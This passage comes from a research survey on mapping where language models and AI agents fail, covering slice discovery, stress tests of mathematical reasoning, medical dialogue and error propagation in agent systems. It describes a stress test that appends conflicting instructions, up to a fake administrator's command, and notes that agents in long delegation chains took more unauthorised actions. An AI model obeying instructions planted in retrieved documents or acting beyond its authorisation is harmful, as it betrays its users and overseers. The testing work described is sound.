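PRIM is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut does little damage. If each cut removes 5% of the remaining runs, PRIM takes about 33 cuts to get from 1,000 runs to about 180. It would be down to 250 after only two cuts if each removed half.

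PRIM produces a series of boxes, and the analyst chooses one by weighing coverage, density and ease of interpretation. Decision trees often achieve better coverage and density, according to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis. The edges of a box are easy to act on. For example, the manager could bring back the supervisor whenever the document office falls more than nine days behind.

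Boxes work less well when a low value of one condition can offset a high value of another. The number of old procedures on the server depends on the number of changes multiplied by the delay. Twenty-four changes a month with a delay of five days are as bad as 12 changes with a delay of ten days, but only the second case exceeds the nine-day limit. Analysts could add the product as a condition. *REDS* (2019) reviews versions of PRIM that instead allow slanted edges, but a factory manager may struggle to use the resulting rule about a weighted sum of four conditions.

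A density of 83% is a forecast for a real factory only if the analysts weight the runs by how often each condition occurs there.

### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

Questions from different benchmarks may have few conditions in common, which makes it hard to group their failures by condition. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) instead groups failures by what went wrong in the answer. Its method, ErrorMap, produced ErrorAtlas, a list of error types.

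ErrorMap first gives each wrong answer to a language model, the analyst, along with the question, any reference answer, and up to three correct answers from other models. The analyst lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and picks out the first major error, since later mistakes often follow from it. Then it writes a summary and a short label. In one case, a model was asked what Tasmar, a drug for Parkinson's disease, contains. Its answer named the active ingredient and explained what the drug does, but left out the inactive ingredients. The analyst's label was "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

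In the second stage, a language model reads the labels in batches, proposes categories and revises them as it reads more. It then assigns every error to a category and can repeat the process within a category to divide it into subcategories.

To build ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues took about 10% of the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets, roughly 7,000 wrong answers. ErrorMap sorted them into 17 main categories. These were the commonest:

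| Error type | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Leaving out something the task required | 15.6% |
| Misunderstanding what the task required | 11.5% |
| Faulty logical reasoning | 9.1% |
| Misidentifying an object, concept or attribute | 9.0% |
| Wrong calculation | 8.5% |

The order is uncertain, despite the precise percentages, because another list in the paper, supposedly sorted by frequency, puts logical reasoning first. The mix of errors also depends on the tasks. On three difficult benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics, faulty reasoning made up 35% of errors and wrong calculation 22%, while omissions fell to 8%. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, and current ones may fail in different proportions.

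Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the labels mostly with a second language model. It accepted 89% of the analyses of single answers in ErrorAtlas. Given the assigned category and a random other one, it picked the assigned category 92% of the time. This second test is easy, because the random alternative to "wrong calculation" might be "unjustified refusal". Using the most similar category as the alternative would make it harder.

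ErrorMap's labels were less stable when the analyst's instructions were reworded. In a manual comparison of 100 pairs of old and new labels, 25 pairs named different errors, and most of the rest differed only in how specific they were. The main categories were more stable, and a new run with reworded instructions and a larger sample reproduced 88% of them. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, ErrorMap's breakdown of GPT-4o's errors was similar to one made by hand, although similar totals don't prove that the two agreed about individual answers.

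A fragility map needs more than a list of error types. ErrorMap covers only wrong answers, so it can show that 15.6% of errors are omissions but not how often a model omits something. A technician also can't use the list to predict whether the assistant will leave out a step. To make a map, developers would have to measure how often each type of error occurs under each condition, as a share of all answers, including correct ones. They might then find, for example, that omissions are common when a procedure has more than 20 steps.

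### How often are the groups real?

All these methods look for groups with many failures, and a thorough enough search will find some by chance. Suppose the assistant gets 40% of 200 questions wrong, and the developers check 40 properties that each apply to half of the questions. Even if none of the properties matters, one or two of them will probably show a gap of 14 percentage points or more in failure rate between questions with and without the property. The developers could also check 780 pairs of properties. A language model can then write a convincing explanation for whichever group has the highest failure rate.

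Researchers can't easily measure how often this happens because error slices have no ground truth, as *HiBug2* (2025) notes. Many therefore test their methods on models with known weak spots. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues created such models with synthetic images in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022). When Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems with known slices, it identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

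Later tests give mixed results. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on four image datasets with known slices. For each known slice, they checked the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster. With ordinary networks, an average of 44% to 75% of these images belonged to the known slice for Domino, depending on the dataset, compared with 0% to 25% for another method, Spotlight.

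A cluster can look much better than it is to a developer who sees only its ten most typical images. On a set of bird photographs, 53% of Domino's top ten belonged to the known slice, but only 5% of the whole cluster did.

Success at finding known slices also doesn't guarantee being right about new ones. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether people's descriptions of new slices were accurate. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs on which a model often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. The students described where the model did badly. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual.

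| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The researchers could test 136 of the 180 descriptions, and about half of those were correct. How well a description fitted its group made almost no difference to whether it was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups.

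A plausible explanation from Johnson and colleagues is that a program that looks for errors may collect the few photographs of giraffes in the shade that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right. "Giraffes in the shade" would then describe the group perfectly, even though the model has no particular trouble with shade. The students also often disagreed. All three people who saw the same group described it the same way in only a quarter of cases.

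Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, ran a similar test on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. They used half of the questions to look for properties that went with errors and kept the other half for checking. To see how large a gap chance could produce, they shuffled each property's labels among the questions. A real property had to stand out from these shuffled versions and then show a gap of at least ten percentage points in the same direction on the held-out questions.

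The procedure worked when the effect was large. In 160 questions about linked tables, the model failed on 65% of those that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others, and this pattern passed both checks. On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, no property passed. Yet SliceLine, a program that searches for slices, had found groups in the LongBench sample with error rates of 85% to 93%, any of which a developer could easily have reported as a discovery. The error rate for the whole sample was 51%.

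In a separate analysis of the LongBench questions, 20 of 34 properties had a gap of at least ten points in the first half of the data. Only one stood out from the decoys, and its gap fell from 36 points to 5 on the held-out questions.

These results don't show that the model's errors on the two benchmarks were random. The samples had only 115 and 150 questions, and in simulations Repantis and colleagues detected a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points with the MuSiQue set-up, and about 46 with LongBench, for them to detect it 80% of the time. A difference is easier to confirm for a single group chosen in advance. If the assistant fails on 60% of questions in the group and 20% of others, about 25 new questions of each kind will usually be enough. If the rates are 30% and 20%, developers need about 300 of each.

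The questions have to be new, and whoever picks them should go by the description alone, without seeing the assistant's answers. Held-out cases reduce false alarms but don't eliminate them. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the LongBench errors so that every pattern was false, their first step reported at least one pattern 23% of the time. Adding the held-out check reduced this to 8.5%. Testers who check many groups also need to correct for the number of comparisons.

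### Does the description name the cause?

A group can pass every test on fresh cases and still have a misleading name. Suppose the assistant fails on 60 of 100 new questions about pumps whose procedure changed this year. The description clearly predicts failure, but the cause could be the pumps, the recent change or something else that these questions share. The developers can find out by changing one feature at a time and asking the same questions again. With invented figures, they might get:

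| Change | Wrong answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Ask about a compressor, with its documents in the same state | 58 |
| Stamp the old procedure "withdrawn" | 15 |
| Remove the old procedure from the library | 6 |

The assistant fails because the library contains old procedures without a stamp. Most of these happen to be for pumps, but the type of machine itself has almost no effect. To check this further, the developers can add an unstamped old procedure for machines outside the group and see whether failures rise there too. They should also read some of the edited questions, because an edit can accidentally change the correct answer or make the question harder.

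Konforti and colleagues make such changes inside the model. Their method works on networks that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size and the background, and then use only these to choose a label. The researchers can therefore set a concept to "present" or "absent" and measure how much the prediction changes. The method groups the wrong predictions by the concepts that affect them most.

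In one group, the combination of background and predicted size led the network to mistake land birds photographed on water for water birds. The network had wrongly predicted that these birds were medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. It classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone doesn't explain the errors. Someone who knew only about the background might have collected more pictures of land birds on water without including enough of the right size.

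Other methods use a separate model to write the explanation, which can be badly wrong. For one group of women whom a network had classified as men, Domino's explanation was "man" and another method's was "native". Konforti and colleagues' method avoids this problem, but it needs reliable concept labels and a special kind of network, so the assistant's developers would have to change the inputs instead.

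If developers can't change the feature, they can check whether failures become more common as cases fit the description better. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that processes images and text to rate how well each part of an image matches a description such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and keeps the description if errors rise with the rating. This helps to weed out false matches, but something that usually accompanies the feature could produce the same trend. The main version also looks at many small ranges of ratings and keeps the steepest rise, so it could pick up chance patterns.

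Several groups may have the same cause. Repantis and colleagues confirmed six patterns in the questions about linked tables, five of which involved long chains of lookups. In an experiment in *HiBug2*, fixing one slice also improved the model's performance on slices that overlapped it. Developers who count every group as a separate fault may therefore greatly overestimate how many repairs they need to make.

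A description that misses the cause can still be useful for a while. The factory manager could prevent many errors by telling technicians not to use the assistant for recently changed pump procedures. But if the document office forgets to stamp the old compressor procedures next month, the warning will not cover them.

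## Where does language-model reasoning break?

Golsefid's study of August 2026 is the clearest published example of a fragility map for language models. It starts with 100 school mathematics problems and alters them with seven families of stressor, at five levels each. Six of the families leave the correct answer unchanged:

- rewording the problem
- adding spelling mistakes and other noise
- changing the layout, but none of the words
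- inserting irrelevant sentences
- padding the problem with related but unnecessary material
- adding instructions that conflict with the task, from a mild suggestion at level 1 to a fake administrator's command at level 5.

The seventh family makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should decline to give a number.

A language model wrote 5,673 altered problems, and automatic checks rejected 1,200 of them. One check tested whether the numbers needed for the answer were still there. For four of the families, a language model also checked whether the new text still implied the original problem. In most families, a language-model judge then checked whether the alteration was of the right kind, for instance whether an inserted sentence was irrelevant. Without these checks, a model could lose marks for correctly solving a problem whose meaning had changed. Golsefid did not compare the checks'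 decisions with human judgments, so some faulty tests may remain among the 4,473 that passed.

Asking a language model for a level 3 change doesn't guarantee getting one, so Golsefid measured the severity afterwards. In five of the families, the level depends on how much of the text changed:

change = 1 − 2M / T

M is the number of matching characters, and T is the combined length of the original and altered texts. If a 200-character problem appears unchanged in a 300-character version, the change is 1 − 400/500 = 20%. Each family has its own cut-offs, so level 3 noise isn't necessarily as severe as level 3 padding.

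The study reports accuracy at each level, as well as "stability", which gives more weight to tests with larger changes. Suppose a model solves two problems with 10% and 20% of their text changed, but fails one with 70% changed. Its accuracy is 67%, but its stability is (10 + 20)/(10 + 20 + 70) = 30%. Golsefid sets the threshold for the collapse point at 80% of the model's accuracy on the unaltered problems.

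### Collapse points of four models

The four models are o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI; two general-purpose models, Google's gemini-2.5-flash and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini; and phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model that anyone can download. The table gives the level at which each one collapsed:

| Stressor family | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | never | never | never | never |
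| Noise | never | never | never | 2 |
| Layout | never | never | never | never |
| Irrelevant sentences | never | never | 1 | never |
| Padding | never | never | 3 | never |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable problems | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

On the unaltered problems, the models' accuracies were 98%, 94%, 89% and 72%, in the same order. Although gpt-4o-mini was more accurate than phi4-mini on these problems, it was less stable under padding, at 65% against 78%, and did slightly worse with irrelevant sentences. With noisy text, gpt-4o-mini did far better, at 85% against 47%. The better choice between the two depends on whether users send long, rambling questions or short, badly typed ones.

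All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, although the two strongest did so only at level 5. Golsefid appends the instructions to the problem itself and counts every wrong answer as a failure, but whether following an instruction is a failure depends on who wrote it. If a user adds "ignore the discount" to a question about prices, a model that ignores the discount may be doing what the user wants. If the same words appear in a document that the maintenance assistant has retrieved, obeying them could be dangerous.

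### Impossible premises

The unanswerable problems come in five types. The models recognised some of them much more often than others:

| Why the problem has no answer | Share recognised |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| It cites fabricated evidence | 78–90% |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
| It concerns something made up | 33–67% |
| Its premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for phi4-mini |

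When the premise was impossible, the three larger models usually did the arithmetic and returned a number, even though the prompt told them not to invent an answer and to explain why the question had none. Few users include such instructions, so the models might make this mistake even more often in ordinary use.

Some of these answers may be reasonable, however. If a problem says that a dragon eats 12 sheep a day, most teachers would expect pupils to calculate how many it eats in a week, whereas a numerical answer is useless if a girl gives away 15 of her 12 apples. The prompt warned about fictional scenarios as well as impossible ones, so a model would lose marks for answering the dragon problem with a number.

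The scoring has other weaknesses. gpt-4o-mini judged whether each model had recognised the problem, although it was itself one of the models with a recognition rate of 7–8%. Golsefid gave it a rubric but did not check its scores against a person's. Every question that came with the warning was unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Phi4-mini's 47% could reflect better judgement or just a greater readiness to refuse. A fairer test would include answerable problems under the same prompt and also count unnecessary refusals.

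### The drop at level 5

The study also combines all seven families into one curve for each model. Accuracy holds up fairly well through level 4, then falls sharply. At level 5, it is 65% for o4-mini, 46% for gemini-2.5-flash and 41% for the other two.

Much of the sharp drop at level 5 comes from how Golsefid numbered the tests, although it looks like a threshold beyond which the models can't cope with more stress. The five levels are different types of unanswerable problem, not increasing amounts of stress, and the impossible premises happen to be level 5. If they had been level 1, the drop would have been at level 1.

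If o4-mini recognised 7% of the impossible premises and solved 97% of all the other problems at level 5, impossible premises would have to make up about 36% of the tests at that level for its average to be 65%. Unanswerable problems of all types make up only 9% of the whole set. The true share of impossible premises at level 5 is probably lower than 36%, because the strongest conflicting instructions also caused errors. Still, the combined curve mostly reflects which tests happened to be at level 5, so the separate rows of the collapse-point table are more useful.

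Even the row for unanswerable problems needs careful reading, because the threshold for collapse differs between models. It is 80% of each model's accuracy on ordinary mathematics, which works out to 78% for o4-mini but only 58% for phi4-mini. Recognising 70% of the questions about unknowable values would therefore count as collapse for o4-mini but not for phi4-mini.

For the mathematics problems, the prompt asked the three hosted models for only a number in a fixed format. The models o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash gave only the number, while gpt-4o-mini and phi4-mini wrote out their steps, which may explain some of the differences between columns. Small differences could also be chance, since each combination of family and level has about 128 tests on average. All four models were well behind the best of 2026 by the time the study appeared, and their successors may collapse in other places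 or not at all.

### The same problems with different numbers

The 100 problems come from an influential earlier study, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). *GSM-Symbolic* turned each problem into a template with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in the blanks to make 50 versions of the 100-problem set, all requiring the same reasoning.

GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models on sets of grade-school math problems made by changing the names and numbers in existing ones. Gemma2-9B's accuracy differed by more than 12 percentage points between its best and worst sets, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Most models did better on the original problems than on the new versions, perhaps because the originals had leaked into their training data, although the difference was negligible for GPT-4o. When the researchers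 added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, accuracy fell by up to 65%. They took these results as evidence that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

The evidence for part of this conclusion is weaker than it first seemed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison between original and new versions for 20 of the models. A model that doesn't understand a problem will probably get most of its 50 versions wrong, so the versions are not independent tests. When the new analysis allowed each problem to have its own difficulty, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

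Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder. When they accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, since there were only 100 original problems. The re-analysis also left out the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops in 2024.

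Golsefid tested older and newer models on the same problems with irrelevant sentences added. The older gpt-4o-mini had a stability of 68%, well below its baseline of 89%. The newer o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash scored 97% and 95%, about the same as their baselines. The added sentences differed from those used in 2024, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of this weakness disappeared within a year or so.

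### Does the fragility come from the scoring?

Early studies of prompt format reported even larger effects. Sclar and colleagues, in 2023 work that Golsefid cites, found that changing only the format could move a model's accuracy on a single task by up to 76 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four models.

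*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rigid scoring caused much of this. Some scoring programs accept the answer only in an exact form, so a model that writes "the second option" instead of "B" gets no credit. Others ignore the written answer and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option.

To test this explanation, they gave seven models the same questions with 12 sets of instructions. They scored the answers in the usual way, then again by having a language model judge whether each response meant the same thing as the correct answer, which it was shown. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the language model judged the answers, the average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point.

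The ranking of the models also became more consistent. The table shows the average rank correlation between one set of instructions and another, where 1 means that the order never changes:

| Benchmark | Usual scoring, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

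The last column is less impressive than it looks because it adds three hosted models that are clearly stronger than the other four on ARC-Challenge, and a ranking is easier to reproduce when the gaps are wide. The order of the original four on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, still changed considerably with the instructions.

Better scoring rules can work as well as a judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual scoring program recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 whether the program or a judge scored the answers.

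For each of six benchmarks, Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions under the 12 sets of instructions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which they present as a sign of stability. For the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the instructions. On GPQA Diamond, that share was 48%.

Average accuracy can stay almost constant when the wording of questions changes, even though individual answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Wording therefore matters less for ranking models than early studies suggested, as long as the answers are scored sensibly. It can still change the answer that someone gets when they ask a single question once.

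An answer that never changes can still be wrong. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives examples in which the model Qwen3-8B responded very consistently to altered versions of a mathematics problem but gave the wrong answer, and others in which its answers varied widely although it solved the original correctly. A fragility map should record both whether answers change and whether they are right.

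### Where in the network failures begin

Han and colleagues tried to find where in a network such failures arise. In *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026), they changed either the names in school mathematics problems or the way the numbers appeared, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They then counted "flips", in which a model solved the original but not the altered version:

| Model | Names changed | Numbers rewritten | All 677 pairs |
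|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These rates are surprisingly high for such small changes, but they overstate the loss of accuracy. They count only flips from right to wrong and leave out problems that the model solved only after the change. The scoring program also required the answer to follow a particular marker, so some flips could be formatting errors of the kind Hua and colleagues describe.

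These language models process text in a series of 28 or 32 layers. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the network's state after each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. In all three models, the words for the original and altered problems diverged at an earlier layer when the answer flipped. In Mistral-7B, for instance, they diverged at layer 9.1 on average for flipped problems and layer 11.6 for the others.

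Han and colleagues then tried activation patching, in which they reran the altered problem but replaced part of the network's state at one layer with the same part from the original problem's run. If this restored the correct answer, the failure had probably passed through that layer. Out of 60 flipped problems for each model, patching a single layer fixed 43 for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. They call Llama's failures "localized", Mistral's "distributed" and Qwen's "entangled".

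Patching can't repair a model in use because it needs a run in which the model has already solved the problem, so the researchers tried repairs without this requirement. The most successful added a constant correction to the network's state, based on the average difference between original and altered problems. It fixed 12.2% of the flips in Llama-3-8B, 7.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 5.2% in Mistral-7B. Retraining a few layers did no better, and editing some of Qwen's weights made that model slightly worse.

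The order of the models fits the prediction that localized failures are the easiest to repair, but with only one model of each type, some other difference between the models could explain it. The repair fixed 27 of 222 flipped problems in Llama and 14 of 195 in Qwen, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the best repair left almost nine-tenths of the flips in place, so developers may do better to rewrite "5 dollars" as "$5" before giving the problem to the model.

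### Errors in the middle of a solution

A model may also have to continue work that already contains a mistake. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. For each of five kinds of alteration, they used 100 problems and compared the models' accuracy after correct and altered steps:

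| Alteration | After correct steps | After altered steps |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong calculation | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| Different units | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| A false claim credited to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Superfluous steps | 97.8% | 97.4% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. After a wrong calculation, the accuracy of Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and that of GPT-4o-mini from 98% to 73%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was essentially unaffected. In one problem, the altered solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and got the final answer wrong. In another, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out a similar error, called it a typo and calculated the correct total.

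Larger models kept more of their accuracy when given wrong calculations. For every tenfold increase in size, the share they kept rose by about 19 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for changed units and about 3 for false claims or missing steps. These figures are approximate because the sizes of several models are unpublished and come from outside estimates.

A false claim can lead a model to a wrong answer even if the model doesn't adopt the claim. One problem was about someone who does five more squats each day, and the altered solution added that the author "thinks 40+5=4". Ministral 8B did not use this equation, but it reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself grew, and answered 60 instead of 45. Most of the models ignored such claims. But the published examples are absurd, so they may be easier to dismiss than a real colleague's plausible mistakes.

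Two other rows of the table are hard to interpret. Many problems don't specify a unit, so a model that answers in seconds instead of hours may be right and still lose marks. In the published example of superfluous steps, the padded solution already states the final answer, so the model hardly has to reason.

The paper puzzlingly marks a six-point drop as statistically significant but not Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 96 to 61 correct answers out of 100, which is far too large to be chance by any ordinary test. Differences of a few points between the largest models, however, could easily be chance.

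### Patients who mislead the doctor

In medicine, the false information may come from the person asking for help. Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *MedDialBench*, had five models act as doctors in 85 cases, while Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient. The doctor could take up to 20 turns to ask questions before naming a diagnosis. With a cooperative patient, the models were right 79% of the time on average. The table shows how many percentage points this changed when the patient was difficult in one of five ways:

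| Aspect of behaviour | Milder form | Stronger form |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | vague: +0.7 | incoherent: +2.4 |
| Understanding | partly mistaken: −5.9 | in complete denial: −10.3 |
| Consistency | occasional contradictions: −3.1 | invented symptoms: −22.4 |
| Openness | reluctant: −2.8 | withholding facts: −9.9 |
| Attitude | impatient: −6.6 | domineering: −8.2 |

Only invented symptoms significantly reduced the accuracy of all five models. The models playing doctors still collected almost as many true facts about patients who invented symptoms as about cooperative ones, but the false information misled them. More questions can uncover a fact that a patient is hiding, but they don't reveal which of the patient's statements are false. Luo and colleagues recommend checking those statements against examinations, laboratory results and medical records.

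They describe the jump from 3.1 to 22.4 points as a threshold effect. But occasionally contradicting oneself and inventing symptoms are different behaviours, so the jump may reflect the type of behaviour rather than its amount, as with the impossible premises at level 5 of the mathematics study. To find a threshold, testers would have to vary the number of invented symptoms from one to several.

Six of the set-ups combined two behaviours. With an adjustment for the baseline, *TestifAI*'s rule for independent stressors becomes:

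expected accuracy = accuracy with A × accuracy with B / baseline accuracy

Invented symptoms alone reduced accuracy to 56%, while incoherent speech alone left it at 81%, slightly above the baseline. The formula therefore predicts 58% for the two together, but the actual figure was 41%. A developer who tested one behaviour at a time would have concluded that incoherent speech was harmless.

The three combinations that included invented symptoms were worse than the formula predicts, while the other three were close to the prediction. One patient had a harmless inner-ear condition that causes dizziness when the head moves. All five models diagnosed it when he only invented symptoms or only withheld facts. When he did both, exaggerating how long the episode lasted and withholding the details that would have corrected that impression, four diagnosed a minor stroke. The fifth, Qwen 3.5 Plus, asked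 whether the dizziness began when he rolled over in bed.

With a cooperative patient, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, at 91%. Its accuracy also fell the most, by 54 points, when the patient both denied real findings and invented false ones. One language model played every patient, and using a different one might change how the models rank. The models being tested also couldn't use the examinations and blood tests that a real doctor relies on to catch a false story, and the study doesn't compare them with human doctors in the same position.

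### Easy questions

The strongest models of late 2026 can solve research problems in mathematics, but they still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, arranged in groups of four closely related questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

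The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required models to be right consistently, over repeated tries and related questions, the five models' average fell to 86% (range 81% to 92%). Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

Much of the drop for the best models is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will succeed on all of four independent tries only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still useful, because a user who relies on a model for four easy tasks needs all four to be right. Each of the five best models succeeded at least once in every group, so their failures seem to be mostly lapses rather than a complete inability to do the task.

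The models would probably score much higher than these percentages on a random selection of easy questions. For a group of questions to enter the exam, at least one of five earlier models had to fail the group's starting question at least once in four tries, and reviewers had to agree that a failure would be shocking.

Some failures depend on a feature that few testers would think to vary. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (January 2026), asked four models to count the items in simple lists. Each list contained one kind of item: addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 differed by 41 percentage points between its best and worst kinds of item. The gap was 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek V3 and 6 for Kimi K2.

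Putting a tag around each item made almost no difference for o3 or Claude, and the gap for o3 tended to widen with more reasoning effort. The better counters had the larger gaps, which Ríos-García and colleagues find surprising, but a model that usually miscounts every kind of item has little room for its accuracy to vary between them. If the maintenance assistant has to count, its developers should test it on the part numbers and sensor codes it will see in use, because a good result with city names may not carry over.

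Most of the remaining errors involve images. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' exam, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. *TuringSpace* (2026) found a similar pattern when leading models tried to solve interactive puzzles that show three-dimensional scenes on a flat screen. The models clicked and dragged accurately, but misreading the screenshot caused 57% of their failures, compared with 36% for faulty reasoning. The most common mistake was misjudging depth.

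Misreading caused 35 of the 63 failures even on puzzles designed to test reasoning, in which the model had to imagine rotating, folding or cutting an object. Seeing the result of an action didn't solve the problem, because the models often misread the new screenshot too.

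## How do failures spread through agents and multi-part systems?

The tests of reasoning mostly involved a language model answering questions by itself. The maintenance assistant also has a search index, a memory, a parts database and a technician who acts on the answer. Each of these brings its own stressors and can pass an error on to the next part. Some invented examples:

| Part | What goes wrong | What happens next |
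|---|---|---|
| Search | It returns a superseded procedure | The model presents the procedure as current |
| Memory | It keeps a wrong note about a machine | The model relies on the note in every later job |
| Parts database | It returns half of a list | The model reports that the other parts are out of stock |
| Handoff between two agents | A summary omits a safety warning | The second agent plans the repair without it |

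Tests of the model on correct inputs would miss all four problems, just as they would miss the superseded procedure. The system also has layers well below the parts a technician would notice. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) divides a system into six layers: service, model, framework, toolkit, platform and infrastructure. It defines a failure as a departure from correct service and a fault as its root cause, so the superseded procedure is a fault and the dangerous instruction is a failure. A map of the whole system should record how often the parts in between stop a fault from causing a failure.

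Adding more agents doesn't necessarily help. Pan and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi that an ideal single decision-maker can outperform a chain of agents if both have the same information and no new information enters along the way. They also cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions in some hierarchies, even when the agents completed more of their tasks.

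### Multiplying success rates

Suppose eight technicians ask the assistant the same question. If each run independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the probability that all eight technicians get a correct answer is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

But an average of 90% can come from very different mixtures of questions:

| Success rates behind the average of 90% | All eight runs succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 43% |
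| 100% on half of the questions, 80% on the other half | 58% |
| 100% on nine questions in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% |

The first row is the worst case for a given average, provided that repeated runs of the same question are independent. Developers can't tell from the average alone which row applies, so they have to run each question several times.

Backups are less reliable when their failures depend on the same cause as the failures they are meant to catch. For instance, the missing "withdrawn" stamp made both the model and the technician likely to miss that the procedure was out of date. Multiplying probabilities as if failures were independent therefore tends to underestimate the reliability of repeated runs and overestimate that of backups.

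Multiplying the success rates of steps in a chain can count the same failure twice, unless each later rate is measured only on cases where the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a search step finds the right procedure for 90% of questions. A model then answers correctly 95% of the time with the right procedure and 20% of the time with a wrong one, so its overall accuracy is 87.5%. A developer who multiplied 90% by 87.5% would conclude that both steps succeed 79% of the time. The true figure is 90% × 95%, or 85.5%, because the 87.5% already includes wrong answers caused by failed searches.

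People have used similar arithmetic to argue that long outputs from language models must go wrong. If each word has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-word text has only a 37% chance of having no errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors cluster and most are harmless, while a mistake in one of a few key words can make the rest of the text wrong. With 20 key words and the same error rate, the chance of a serious mistake is at most 2%. That limit holds whether or not errors cluster, so the low figure depends mostly on the assumption that few words matter. This seems plausible for an essay, but less so for a long calculation or a list of repair steps.

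### Has reliability risen with capability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of an agent's reliability, where an agent is a model that takes actions with tools. They group the measures into four dimensions, drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries:

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
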